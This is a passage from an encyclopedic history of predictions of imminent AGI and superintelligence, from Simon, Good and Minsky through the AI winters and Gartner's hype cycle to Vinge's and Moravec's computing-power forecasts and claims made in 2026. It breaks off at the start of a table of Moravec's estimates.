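# Hype cycles and predictions of imminent superintelligence, from the 1950s to 2026

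## What is being predicted and who has predicted it

Since the 1950s, scientists, futurists and company executives have predicted that machines will soon equal or exceed human intelligence. Many of the dates they gave have passed without this happening, but new predictions have continued to appear. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment firm SoftBank, said that artificial general intelligence was "coming very, very soon". Hanna and Bender (2025) quote his remark with scorn in *The Myth of AGI*. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that it had arrived. Two months later the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely come in 2027. These are near-term announcements, meaning claims that such a machine exists or will exist within a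 few years.

People have predicted imminent breakthroughs in AI for seventy years, so anyone who knows the history will ask how much weight a new prediction deserves. Counting the failed predictions answers only part of that question, because they concerned several different events, the terms used for those events have changed meaning, and the people who made the predictions had different reasons and different stakes.

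### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 for systems that could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation, according to *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the phrase in 2001. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts that he was suggesting a title for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

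The term AGI has since taken on several meanings. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Surveys of experts often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines this as systems able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a lower bar than outperforming humans. Press reports in December 2024 described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that would count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to earn at least $100 billion in profits.

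Whether a prediction of AGI came true can depend on which definition is chosen. Suppose that someone in 2013 predicted AGI within ten years. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University published an essay arguing that AGI already existed, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, explains Agüera y Arcas's reasoning that predicting the next word of a text requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a machine that masters language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. By that standard, the 2013 prediction came true just within its deadline.

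Whether the same machine counts as AGI depends on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, so by this standard the same forecaster was wrong by a wide margin. (GPT-5 reached 57% in 2025, with long-term memory among its worst gaps; both models are now old.) Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent machine would learn better than people do from far less reading, which the systems of 2026 still cannot do.

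Superintelligence is a higher bar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, covers any intellect that performs far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes machines that surpass people only at single tasks such as chess, as machines have long done. An earlier version from 1997, in the Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence*, compares the intellect with "the best human brains" and lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields.

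Generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A system can be superhuman but narrow, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic, or general but barely articulate, as the first large language models were. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, so a modest claim about AGI can be mistaken for a claim about superintelligence.

Official American usage has made the term "superintelligence" more ambiguous. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order keeps the old legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, including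 a spam filter. California's governor responded by ordering state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Someone who predicted superintelligence by 2026 can therefore cite a presidential order as proof, though the order changes only the terminology and has no bearing on whether any system meets Bostrom's definition.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, first described by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Its speed would depend on which parts of AI development the loop includes. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves only its own software, a wider one in which it also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" one that extends to producing the chips. Software would probably come first, because training a new model takes less time than anything else in the chain, and chip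 production last, because it requires building factories. People who predict an intelligence explosion can therefore disagree about whether the world will have much time to notice it.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence comes into being. Some accounts add that nobody can foresee events after that point, but this is disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who appears often in this history, sorted uses of the term into three schools in his essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder one.

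The accelerating-change school includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart. Its core claim is that people underestimate future change because they expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as past decades did, when in fact technology helps produce more technology. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, that can be used to predict fairly precisely when a given invention, including AI, will arrive. Of the three schools, this one most readily produces dated predictions.

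Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its original sense of an event horizon. On this view, human brains have so far produced all social and technical progress, and the future becomes different in kind once something smarter takes over. In the strong version, that future is wholly unpredictable. A person would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move, and the same should hold for a superhuman mind acting in the world. The analogy is imperfect because a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict who will win. The claim also covers only what happens after smarter-than-human intelligence arrives, so people can still estimate when it will arrive, as Vinge did.

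Good and Yudkowsky himself advocate the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that minds improved by technology will be better at improving minds. Its strong claim compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out or runs away depending on how many further fissions each fission causes. The equivalent here is *k*, the average number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement in intelligence causes. If *k* is 0.9, one initial improvement yields ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9)), and the process fizzles. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements, and growth continues until it meets some physical limit. The argument concerns what happens once *k* passes 1, and does not by itself give a date for that.

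Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, through the arrival of superhuman AI and on to 2099 contradicts two of the strong claims. These are the event horizon, which holds that no one can know what follows that arrival, and the strong intelligence explosion, in which progress would outpace the old curve. Predictions of "the singularity" therefore have to be judged separately. If one of Kurzweil's curves failed, that would be evidence against his method of predicting when inventions will arrive, but it would not weaken Good's argument.

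The term "singularity" had other meanings too. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a futurist group, defined it as the moment "when technological development will be at its fastest", which nobody could identify until development had slowed. Yudkowsky also mocked a version, picked up from a blog post about a newspaper article, in which "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing" was about to happen. Much of the later mockery was aimed at that version.

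### The people who made the predictions

Academic AI researchers made the first predictions, and several founders of the field gave dates in the 1950s and 1960s. When the machines fell short, funding and interest declined in slumps that researchers call AI winters. By the 1990s the field had become so cautious that, as Goertzel recalls in Musser's article, a person who talked of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". The small group that took up AGI was reacting against that caution.

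A second source of predictions was a community of futurists who talked mostly by email. The Extropians mailing list, most active in the 1990s, was a forum for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence and transhumanism, opened in February 2000 for readers who were no longer shocked by the idea of a singularity. The non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was founded in July 2000 and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

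Some of these people meant to bring the event about. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Plan to Singularity*, from around the time of SIAI's founding, "I intend to spend my life making it real." In September 2000 he contrasted the transhumanists of the 1980s, who had ideas for defending the world against runaway nanomachines, with the "Singularitarians" of the 1990s, who proposed to bypass the problem with superintelligence. Leitl (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, objected on the Extropians list that the plan spared people a death by a thousand cuts only to have them "vanish in the maw of the Behemoth".

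Most people now hear these predictions from AI companies. OpenAI has AGI written into its charter, and Google DeepMind has published a scale of levels for measuring progress toward it. These companies have better access to the evidence than any outsider, including models they have not released. They also use their predictions to raise capital, which is a reason for distrust but does not make the predictions wrong. Hanna and Bender go further and argue that AGI is a vague label that lets executives collect billions while escaping accountability.

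The three groups have always overlapped. Atkins (2000), in the October post *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, spoke up for SIAI on the Extropians list and supported the point by forwarding an SL4 message by Goertzel, the researcher whose book popularized the term AGI. Legg, who had suggested the term, later co-founded one of the leading companies. Some of the people who predict that superintelligence will arrive soon therefore learned this from each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

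### When a prediction can be checked

A prediction is checkable only if someone other than its author can tell whether it came true. This requires a stated event, a date, and preferably a probability.

Most near-term announcements do not clearly define the event they announce. Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of the new model GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. No generally accepted test exists. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed a more specific standard, in which success at eight or more of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality, and Marcus compared Huang's statement with that list.

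A forecast can name a specific test and still be ambiguous. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software connecting it to the test and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Anyone forecasting "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would need to specify which software the model would use.

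Predicted dates can also be hard to judge, though they look simpler than predicted events. The entry *Vernor Vinge* in an anonymous online archive of AI predictions marks Vinge's forecast as failed in 2023, thirty years after the essay that contained it. But Vinge had also given a range ending in 2030, and he stood by that range in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

The absence of AGI by 2020 counts more against someone who was 95% sure it would arrive by then than against someone who put the chance at 30%, because the second person thought it probably wouldn't. A single outcome can rarely show whether a careful forecaster's probabilities were right or wrong. Assessing calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, takes many forecasts. If a person gives even odds to each of twenty events and ten of them occur, the calibration is perfect,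 although a hostile reader could list ten failures.

The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues comes close to meeting all three requirements. It gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The companion forecast about AI researchers is harder to check. It predicts roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI, and no company will ever face exactly that choice. It also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it would not count as wrong if the companies held back. Still, forecasts this detailed can be compared with later events in a way that "very, very soon" cannot. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reviewed an earlier scenario of theirs and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65%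 of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

The evidence on the longer record varies in quality. Papers, essays and mailing-list messages from the time preserve what people predicted, and how confidently, before hindsight could alter the account. Jokes and satire show when "soon" had become a cliché, and to whom, though they are poor evidence about machines. Collections of old predictions provide the closest thing to a failure rate, provided that the collectors did not pick predictions for being wrong. In surveys, many people answer the same question at once, so the results show how expectations change over the years. Scored forecasts test whether anyone's probabilities are reliable. Company announcements are useful when executives' claims can be compared with outside testers' findings. How far a string of false alarms should lower belief in the next one is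 a question for probability theory that this evidence cannot settle, because the answer depends on how likely the same alarms would have been if the event really were close.

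## Researchers' early predictions, the AI winters and the hype cycle model

Some of the best-known early predictions come from a speech Herbert Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon was a social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics. The published version of the speech, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), lists Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, as co-author.

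### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Simon's speech started from a kind of problem that computers could not yet handle. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, "is searching for words, not numbers", and lacks the clear goal and known method of calculation that a factory schedule has. In the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon says that computers could now begin on such problems by using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer.

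The main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Gigerenzer and Goldstein write in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that it compared its current position with the goal and chose steps that reduced the difference. Simon also mentioned programs that designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers and composed counterpoint. He warned that successful examples were "still very few".

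Simon then predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Within the same period, he expected a computer to "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and to write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about programs. He gave no date for his largest claim, that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

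The mathematician Richard Bellman (1958) objected at once in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, offering forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." He thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summed up the charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". They answered that they used the disputed words exactly as people do when describing human behaviour.

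The ten years ran out in 1967 with no computer chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, according to Scientific American. Simon acknowledged that he had been off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. A bigger error than the date was the belief, held by many early researchers, that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Deep Blue played great chess but could do nothing else.

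Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, suggested a 1996 result as the predicted theorem. Software at Argonne National Laboratory had proved that Robbins algebras are Boolean, settling a question Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. The program proved the theorem but did not discover it, so this was at best a partial success, 39 years after the speech. AI systems have since proved far more important results, including a 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow.

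Simon's prediction about music is almost impossible to score because he did not say how many critics would have to agree, and he reported in the same speech that a "competent judge" already found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting. He was right about the direction psychology would take but expected the change too soon. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. It is doubtful that "most theories" ever took the form he predicted.

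Simon never recanted his predictions. In an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again. "Some people never seem to learn," he added. His verdict is defensible if a forecast should identify what machines will eventually do, but the ten-year timeline would have misled anyone who planned around it.

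### Simon on "any work that a man can do"

In his most quoted sentence, Simon predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Simon wrote it in a 1960 essay about whether machines would manage corporations. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, depending on the date used, and no machine of the 1980s came close to that ability.

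In context the sentence is less extreme. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, checked the original texts and found that Simon expected plenty of work to remain for people because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does clerical work a hundred times as fast as a person but operates an earth-mover only twice as fast. The machine is then far more valuable in the office, so people keep driving the earth-movers even though the machine is better at both jobs. Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work on rough terrain, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

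Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, treats this principle as central to Simon's essay, which he reads as a vision of the machine-aided offices and factories of the late twentieth century. Simon's economic expectations fit that reading. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) mocked "the bogeyman of automation" and projected an average income of $14,000 a year for 1986 and $28,000 for 2006. Doubling in twenty years means growth of about 3.5% a year, which is brisk but not unusual, and someone who expected machines to take over all human work by 1980 would be unlikely to have forecast it.

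### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good clearly meant a machine that surpasses people, so his predictions cannot be softened in this way. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. His guess was conditional on such a machine being built within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

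Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that a lizard is limited by its small brain, so a bigger machine of the same kind could reach the level of a human baby, and a little more money would buy "the baby Newton". People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow.

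Good guessed, "for what it is worth", a date of 1978 and a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million with a tenfold margin either way. He based the cost on the ten billion neurons he attributed to the cerebral cortex. The weak point is the step from lizard to baby, which assumes that they differ mainly in size.

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's 1965 statement that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work, was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. By 1970 he was guessing 1994, give or take ten years. This was about fifteen years later than the date he had first estimated eleven years before. All of these dates have passed. However, the 1965 statement claimed only a better-than-even chance, so its failure is weaker evidence against Good's judgement than the failure of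 a confident prediction would have been.

Good was much better at predicting what the machines would be like. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and a passage collected by Organism.earth adds that it would probably need to be "ultraparallel". Today's language models are large artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel chips. In 1962 he had also written that if machine intelligence hit a ceiling, the result might be machines that translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but mostly without inspiration. This describes the language models of the early 2020s fairly well, though Good thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling.

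### Minsky and the *Life* magazine quotation

Marvin Minsky of MIT said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his listeners' lifetime. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016, before any machine had done so. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A generation later, in the mid-1990s, computers could beat strong chess players but could not hold a conversation or reliably describe a photograph. The 1967 claim came much closer to the truth in the 2020s, after about another generation.

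The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky may not be his. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would also educate itself, and within months its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach reported that other researchers thought this was wishful and said they would need 15 years.

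Minsky vehemently denied making the statement, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Other problems in Darrach's article give some reason to believe him. The article opens with the robot Shakey rolling down a corridor, looking into rooms and pushing a ramp into place. But Bertram Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors". The article also misspells Shakey's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

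Muehlhauser, who gathered these objections, is also cautious about Minsky's own account. Minsky remembered sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him saying so dates from 1981, after the optimism had collapsed. The magazine's quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed, although it is a good indication of what a mass-market magazine would print. The same article also reported difficulties. Shakey understood about 100 words of English, and Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert said that it took a page of instructions to tell a computer that when Mary had a little lamb "she didn't have it for lunch".

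### How common the optimism was

Most of the famous quotations come from three or four men. Muehlhauser examined whether their views were typical of the field and concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. The vast majority of early AI papers contain nothing about how soon human-level machines would arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress also had less reason to write about it, so the surviving predictions probably overstate how hopeful the field was.

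Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where the field got its name. In 1963 he wrote that the day when machines got smarter than people and started to take over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, argued with McCarthy and Minsky at a panel in 1961. Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone does arithmetic almost three million times as fast. Minsky also offered to bet that the machine could learn to read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait ..."

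A 1972 survey supports the same conclusion. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% within 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, put them more than 50 years away, or after 2022. The short timelines for which the period is remembered were therefore a minority view, and the largest group could still be right.

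Muehlhauser also tried to judge whether he would have been fooled. He thinks he might well have been if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the methods then in use. Muehlhauser found the critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he admits that he read it knowing what happened over the next fifty years. Still, his experiment suggests that checking whether anyone answered the technical objections made at the time is a better habit than counting failed predictions. According to Muehlhauser, AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus, and often misrepresented him when they did.

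### Lost funding and the first AI winter

Machine translation was the first part of AI to lose its funding. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government, reported that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in "immediate prospect". The government then cancelled all funding for translation projects. Shannon had identified the difficulty three years earlier. To produce a first-rate translation, a computer would need at least a primitive notion of what the text meant, and nobody knew how to give it one.

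In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the whole field of AI for the British government's research council. The government used his report as the basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities. One of his main complaints was about the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each further step of a problem. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves. Looking four moves ahead means examining 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences, and looking eight moves ahead means examining more than two trillion. Heuristics reduce these numbers, but a program that can handle a toy problem may still be useless on a real one. *Fortune* magazine later used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that anyone who gets a simple system to work is already on the way to a truly intelligent one.

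Disappointed promises only partly explain the funding cuts. In the United States, the Mansfield Amendment required the military's research agency to support work with a direct military use, which would have hurt basic AI research even if every prediction had come true. Neural network research lost nearly all its funding after 1969 because Minsky and Papert had proved that simple networks could not perform certain tasks, and funders lost interest in networks in general.

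Historians disagree about how severe this first AI winter was. Nils Nilsson, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, described 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered MIT's laboratory as growing explosively in 1974. Accounts of researchers' ambitions differ less. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard general intelligence would be and had largely stopped predicting when it would arrive.

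### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Funding returned for expert systems, more modest programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

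At a panel in 1984, well before the boom ended, the AI researcher Drew McDermott described a "deep unease" among experienced colleagues, who feared that inflated expectations would end in disaster. The term "AI Winter" began as his name for that disaster. As they had feared, companies lost interest in expert systems around the end of the decade, because the systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases that their rules did not cover. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the machines it had promised. When the journalist John Horgan prepared to visit Minsky the following year, colleagues advised him not to ask too bluntly about AI's "falling fortunes", as he recounts in Horgan (2026), *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*.

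Muehlhauser thinks this was mostly not a second false alarm about human-level AI. The excitement was about profitable, narrow software, and even the enthusiastic articles in *Fortune* said that real machine intelligence would need many more years and several breakthroughs. In one collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI, he found only three published between 1971 and 1992, all of which extended trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. It is therefore a mistake to count the second AI winter as another failed prediction of AGI.

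### The hype cycle model

The market research firm Gartner has turned this kind of story into a general model. It began publishing its hype cycles in 1995, according to Armour (2017), in *More than the Hype*. Each chart plots expectations against time and places technologies at one of five stages, which New Electronics' *IoT set to disappoint, if Hype Cycle is to be believed* lists. Expert systems make a convenient illustration:

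1. **Innovation trigger.** A demonstration or early product attracts attention, as R1 did.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** Publicity and investment run ahead of results. By the late 1980s nearly every major American corporation had an AI group.
3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Products disappoint, and investors and the press move on.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** The remaining users learn where the technology works and where it does not.
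5. **Plateau of productivity.** People value the technology realistically and adoption spreads. Rule-based software is now common in business, and hardly anyone calls it AI.

Steinert and Leifer's *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010) identifies two theories behind the model. In one, expectations rise sharply and then collapse. In the other, the S-curve, a technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Adding the two curves together produces the hype cycle's peak, dip and plateau. Part of the line therefore describes what people think and part describes what the technology can do, though the vertical axis is labelled only "expectations".

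In Gartner's report *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) present the charts as a "scorecard to separate hype from reality" that also helps companies decide when to adopt a technology. Gartner promises its clients a view of how a technology "will evolve over time". CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* credits a 1999 chart on e-business with predicting both the dot-com crash and the later growth of online trade into ordinary business.

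One success is not enough to test the hype cycle model, and the technology writer David Gerard argues that the model has no empirical basis. He traces the idea to a short magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who admits that he never quantified his observation. Gerard also points out that the curve is useful to promoters of failed products, who can always say that they are in the trough and due to recover. Continued failure can't disprove this claim unless the chart shows how long the trough will last.

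A fair test of the hype cycle follows the same technologies from one year's chart to the next. Steinert and Leifer combined successive charts to do this, because a single chart is only a snapshot. In 2024, *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that only about a fifth pass through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Many others succeed without a slump. Of those that do fall into the trough, it estimated that six in ten never climb out. Entering the trough is therefore, if anything, a bad sign, although the curve shows every technology recovering.

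AI does not fit the hype cycle model well either. The field has had at least three peaks, in the 1960s, the 1980s and the 2020s, while the model allows for one. Neural networks fell into a trough after 1969 and eventually became the basis of nearly all modern AI, but an investor in 1975 could not have used the curve to predict whether or when they would recover.

### What promises do

In the hype cycle model, hype is a mood that rises and falls, but sociologists of expectations such as Harro van Lente and Nik Brown see promises as changing how people act. A research group promises a result to win support. Once a funder accepts, the promise becomes a requirement that the group has to meet or explain away. Competitors then adjust their own plans, because staying out looks riskier than joining in. Japan's Fifth Generation project had this effect almost immediately. American companies and the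 British government committed money in response when Japan had only announced a plan.

Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". If promises grow when money is short, a bold announcement reflects the speaker's finances as well as the technology. After the winters, however, a researcher who spoke of human-level AI risked ridicule, so the shortage of such predictions around 1990 is weak evidence of what well-informed people privately thought possible.

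### Whether expectations can predict capability

In 2025 Gartner placed generative AI in the trough of disillusionment, and talk of an investment bubble spread. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and took over much of the programming at the leading AI laboratories. Anyone who had read Gartner's curve as a forecast of AI's abilities would have expected little progress for a few years.

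Gartner may still have been right about the mood. Many companies had bought AI products that did not pay for themselves, and their disappointment is compatible with rapid progress in the laboratories. AI had also progressed during an earlier period of low expectations. The Robbins proof and Deep Blue's victory came in 1996 and 1997, when AI was so out of fashion that few people would admit to working on general intelligence. AI kept improving in part because computers were getting faster, regardless of the field's reputation.

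A curve of expectations therefore cannot predict capability on its own. Expectations can still affect capability indirectly by changing funding. The collapse of confidence in 1966 ended American government support for machine translation, and a collapse today could cut spending on the chips and data centres that AI companies use to train their models. Forecasting the effect would require knowing how much of current progress depends on that spending, which Gartner's chart does not show.

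## Predictions in the futurist community from 1993 to 2012

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and expected the human era to end shortly afterwards.

### Vinge's window

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Anyone can keep saying "thirty years from now" indefinitely, so in response Vinge also named calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

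Vinge based the forecast mainly on the steady growth of computing power. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: an AI, a large computer network that "wakes up", a very close link between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The forecast could still hold if one route failed, but a halt in hardware progress would have hurt all four. The first three relied on better hardware, and Vinge later added that the fourth did too, indirectly.

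Vinge also described how his prediction might fail. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed that computers would match the brain's processing power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, so the machines of 1992 might be too weak by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. Progress had not leveled off by 2010. The fastest computers were doing more than a thousand trillion operations a second, and Vinge told an AI conference that the singularity was still the "most likely non-catastrophic outcome", on his original schedule.

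In comments he added to the essay in 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge raised what he now considered the strongest objection, which he had missed ten years earlier, that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain but never learn to organise it. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under this law, if hardware improves tenfold every five years, software gains only a fixed amount in the same period, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in what computers can do. Anyone who forecasts AI from computing power has to assume that something like this law is false.

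Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence runs from 2005 to the end of 2030. That 25-year range is wide, but it opened 12 years after he wrote, so he was right to expect no such intelligence in the 1990s. Good and the early Simon were wrong about their own near future.

### Forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how much computing power a humanlike machine would need. His paper appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which a message titled *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998) advertised to the Extropians. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, because neuroscientists understood it well and engineers had written programs that did a similar job:

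1. A human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.
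4. On the trend of the late 1990s, cheap computers would reach that speed in the 2020s.

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target, but Moravec did not expect anyone to use them for AI. He asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" when real humans were plentiful and inexpensive. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

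The third step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per unit of volume as the retina. Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate. Its chess chips did the work of a computer with a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply, so the agreement doesn't do much to confirm the estimate.

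*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) is Moravec's unusually frank history of his own predicted dates. He started making predictions in the early 1970s, when his adviser, John McCarthy, maintained that existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | What would supply them | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
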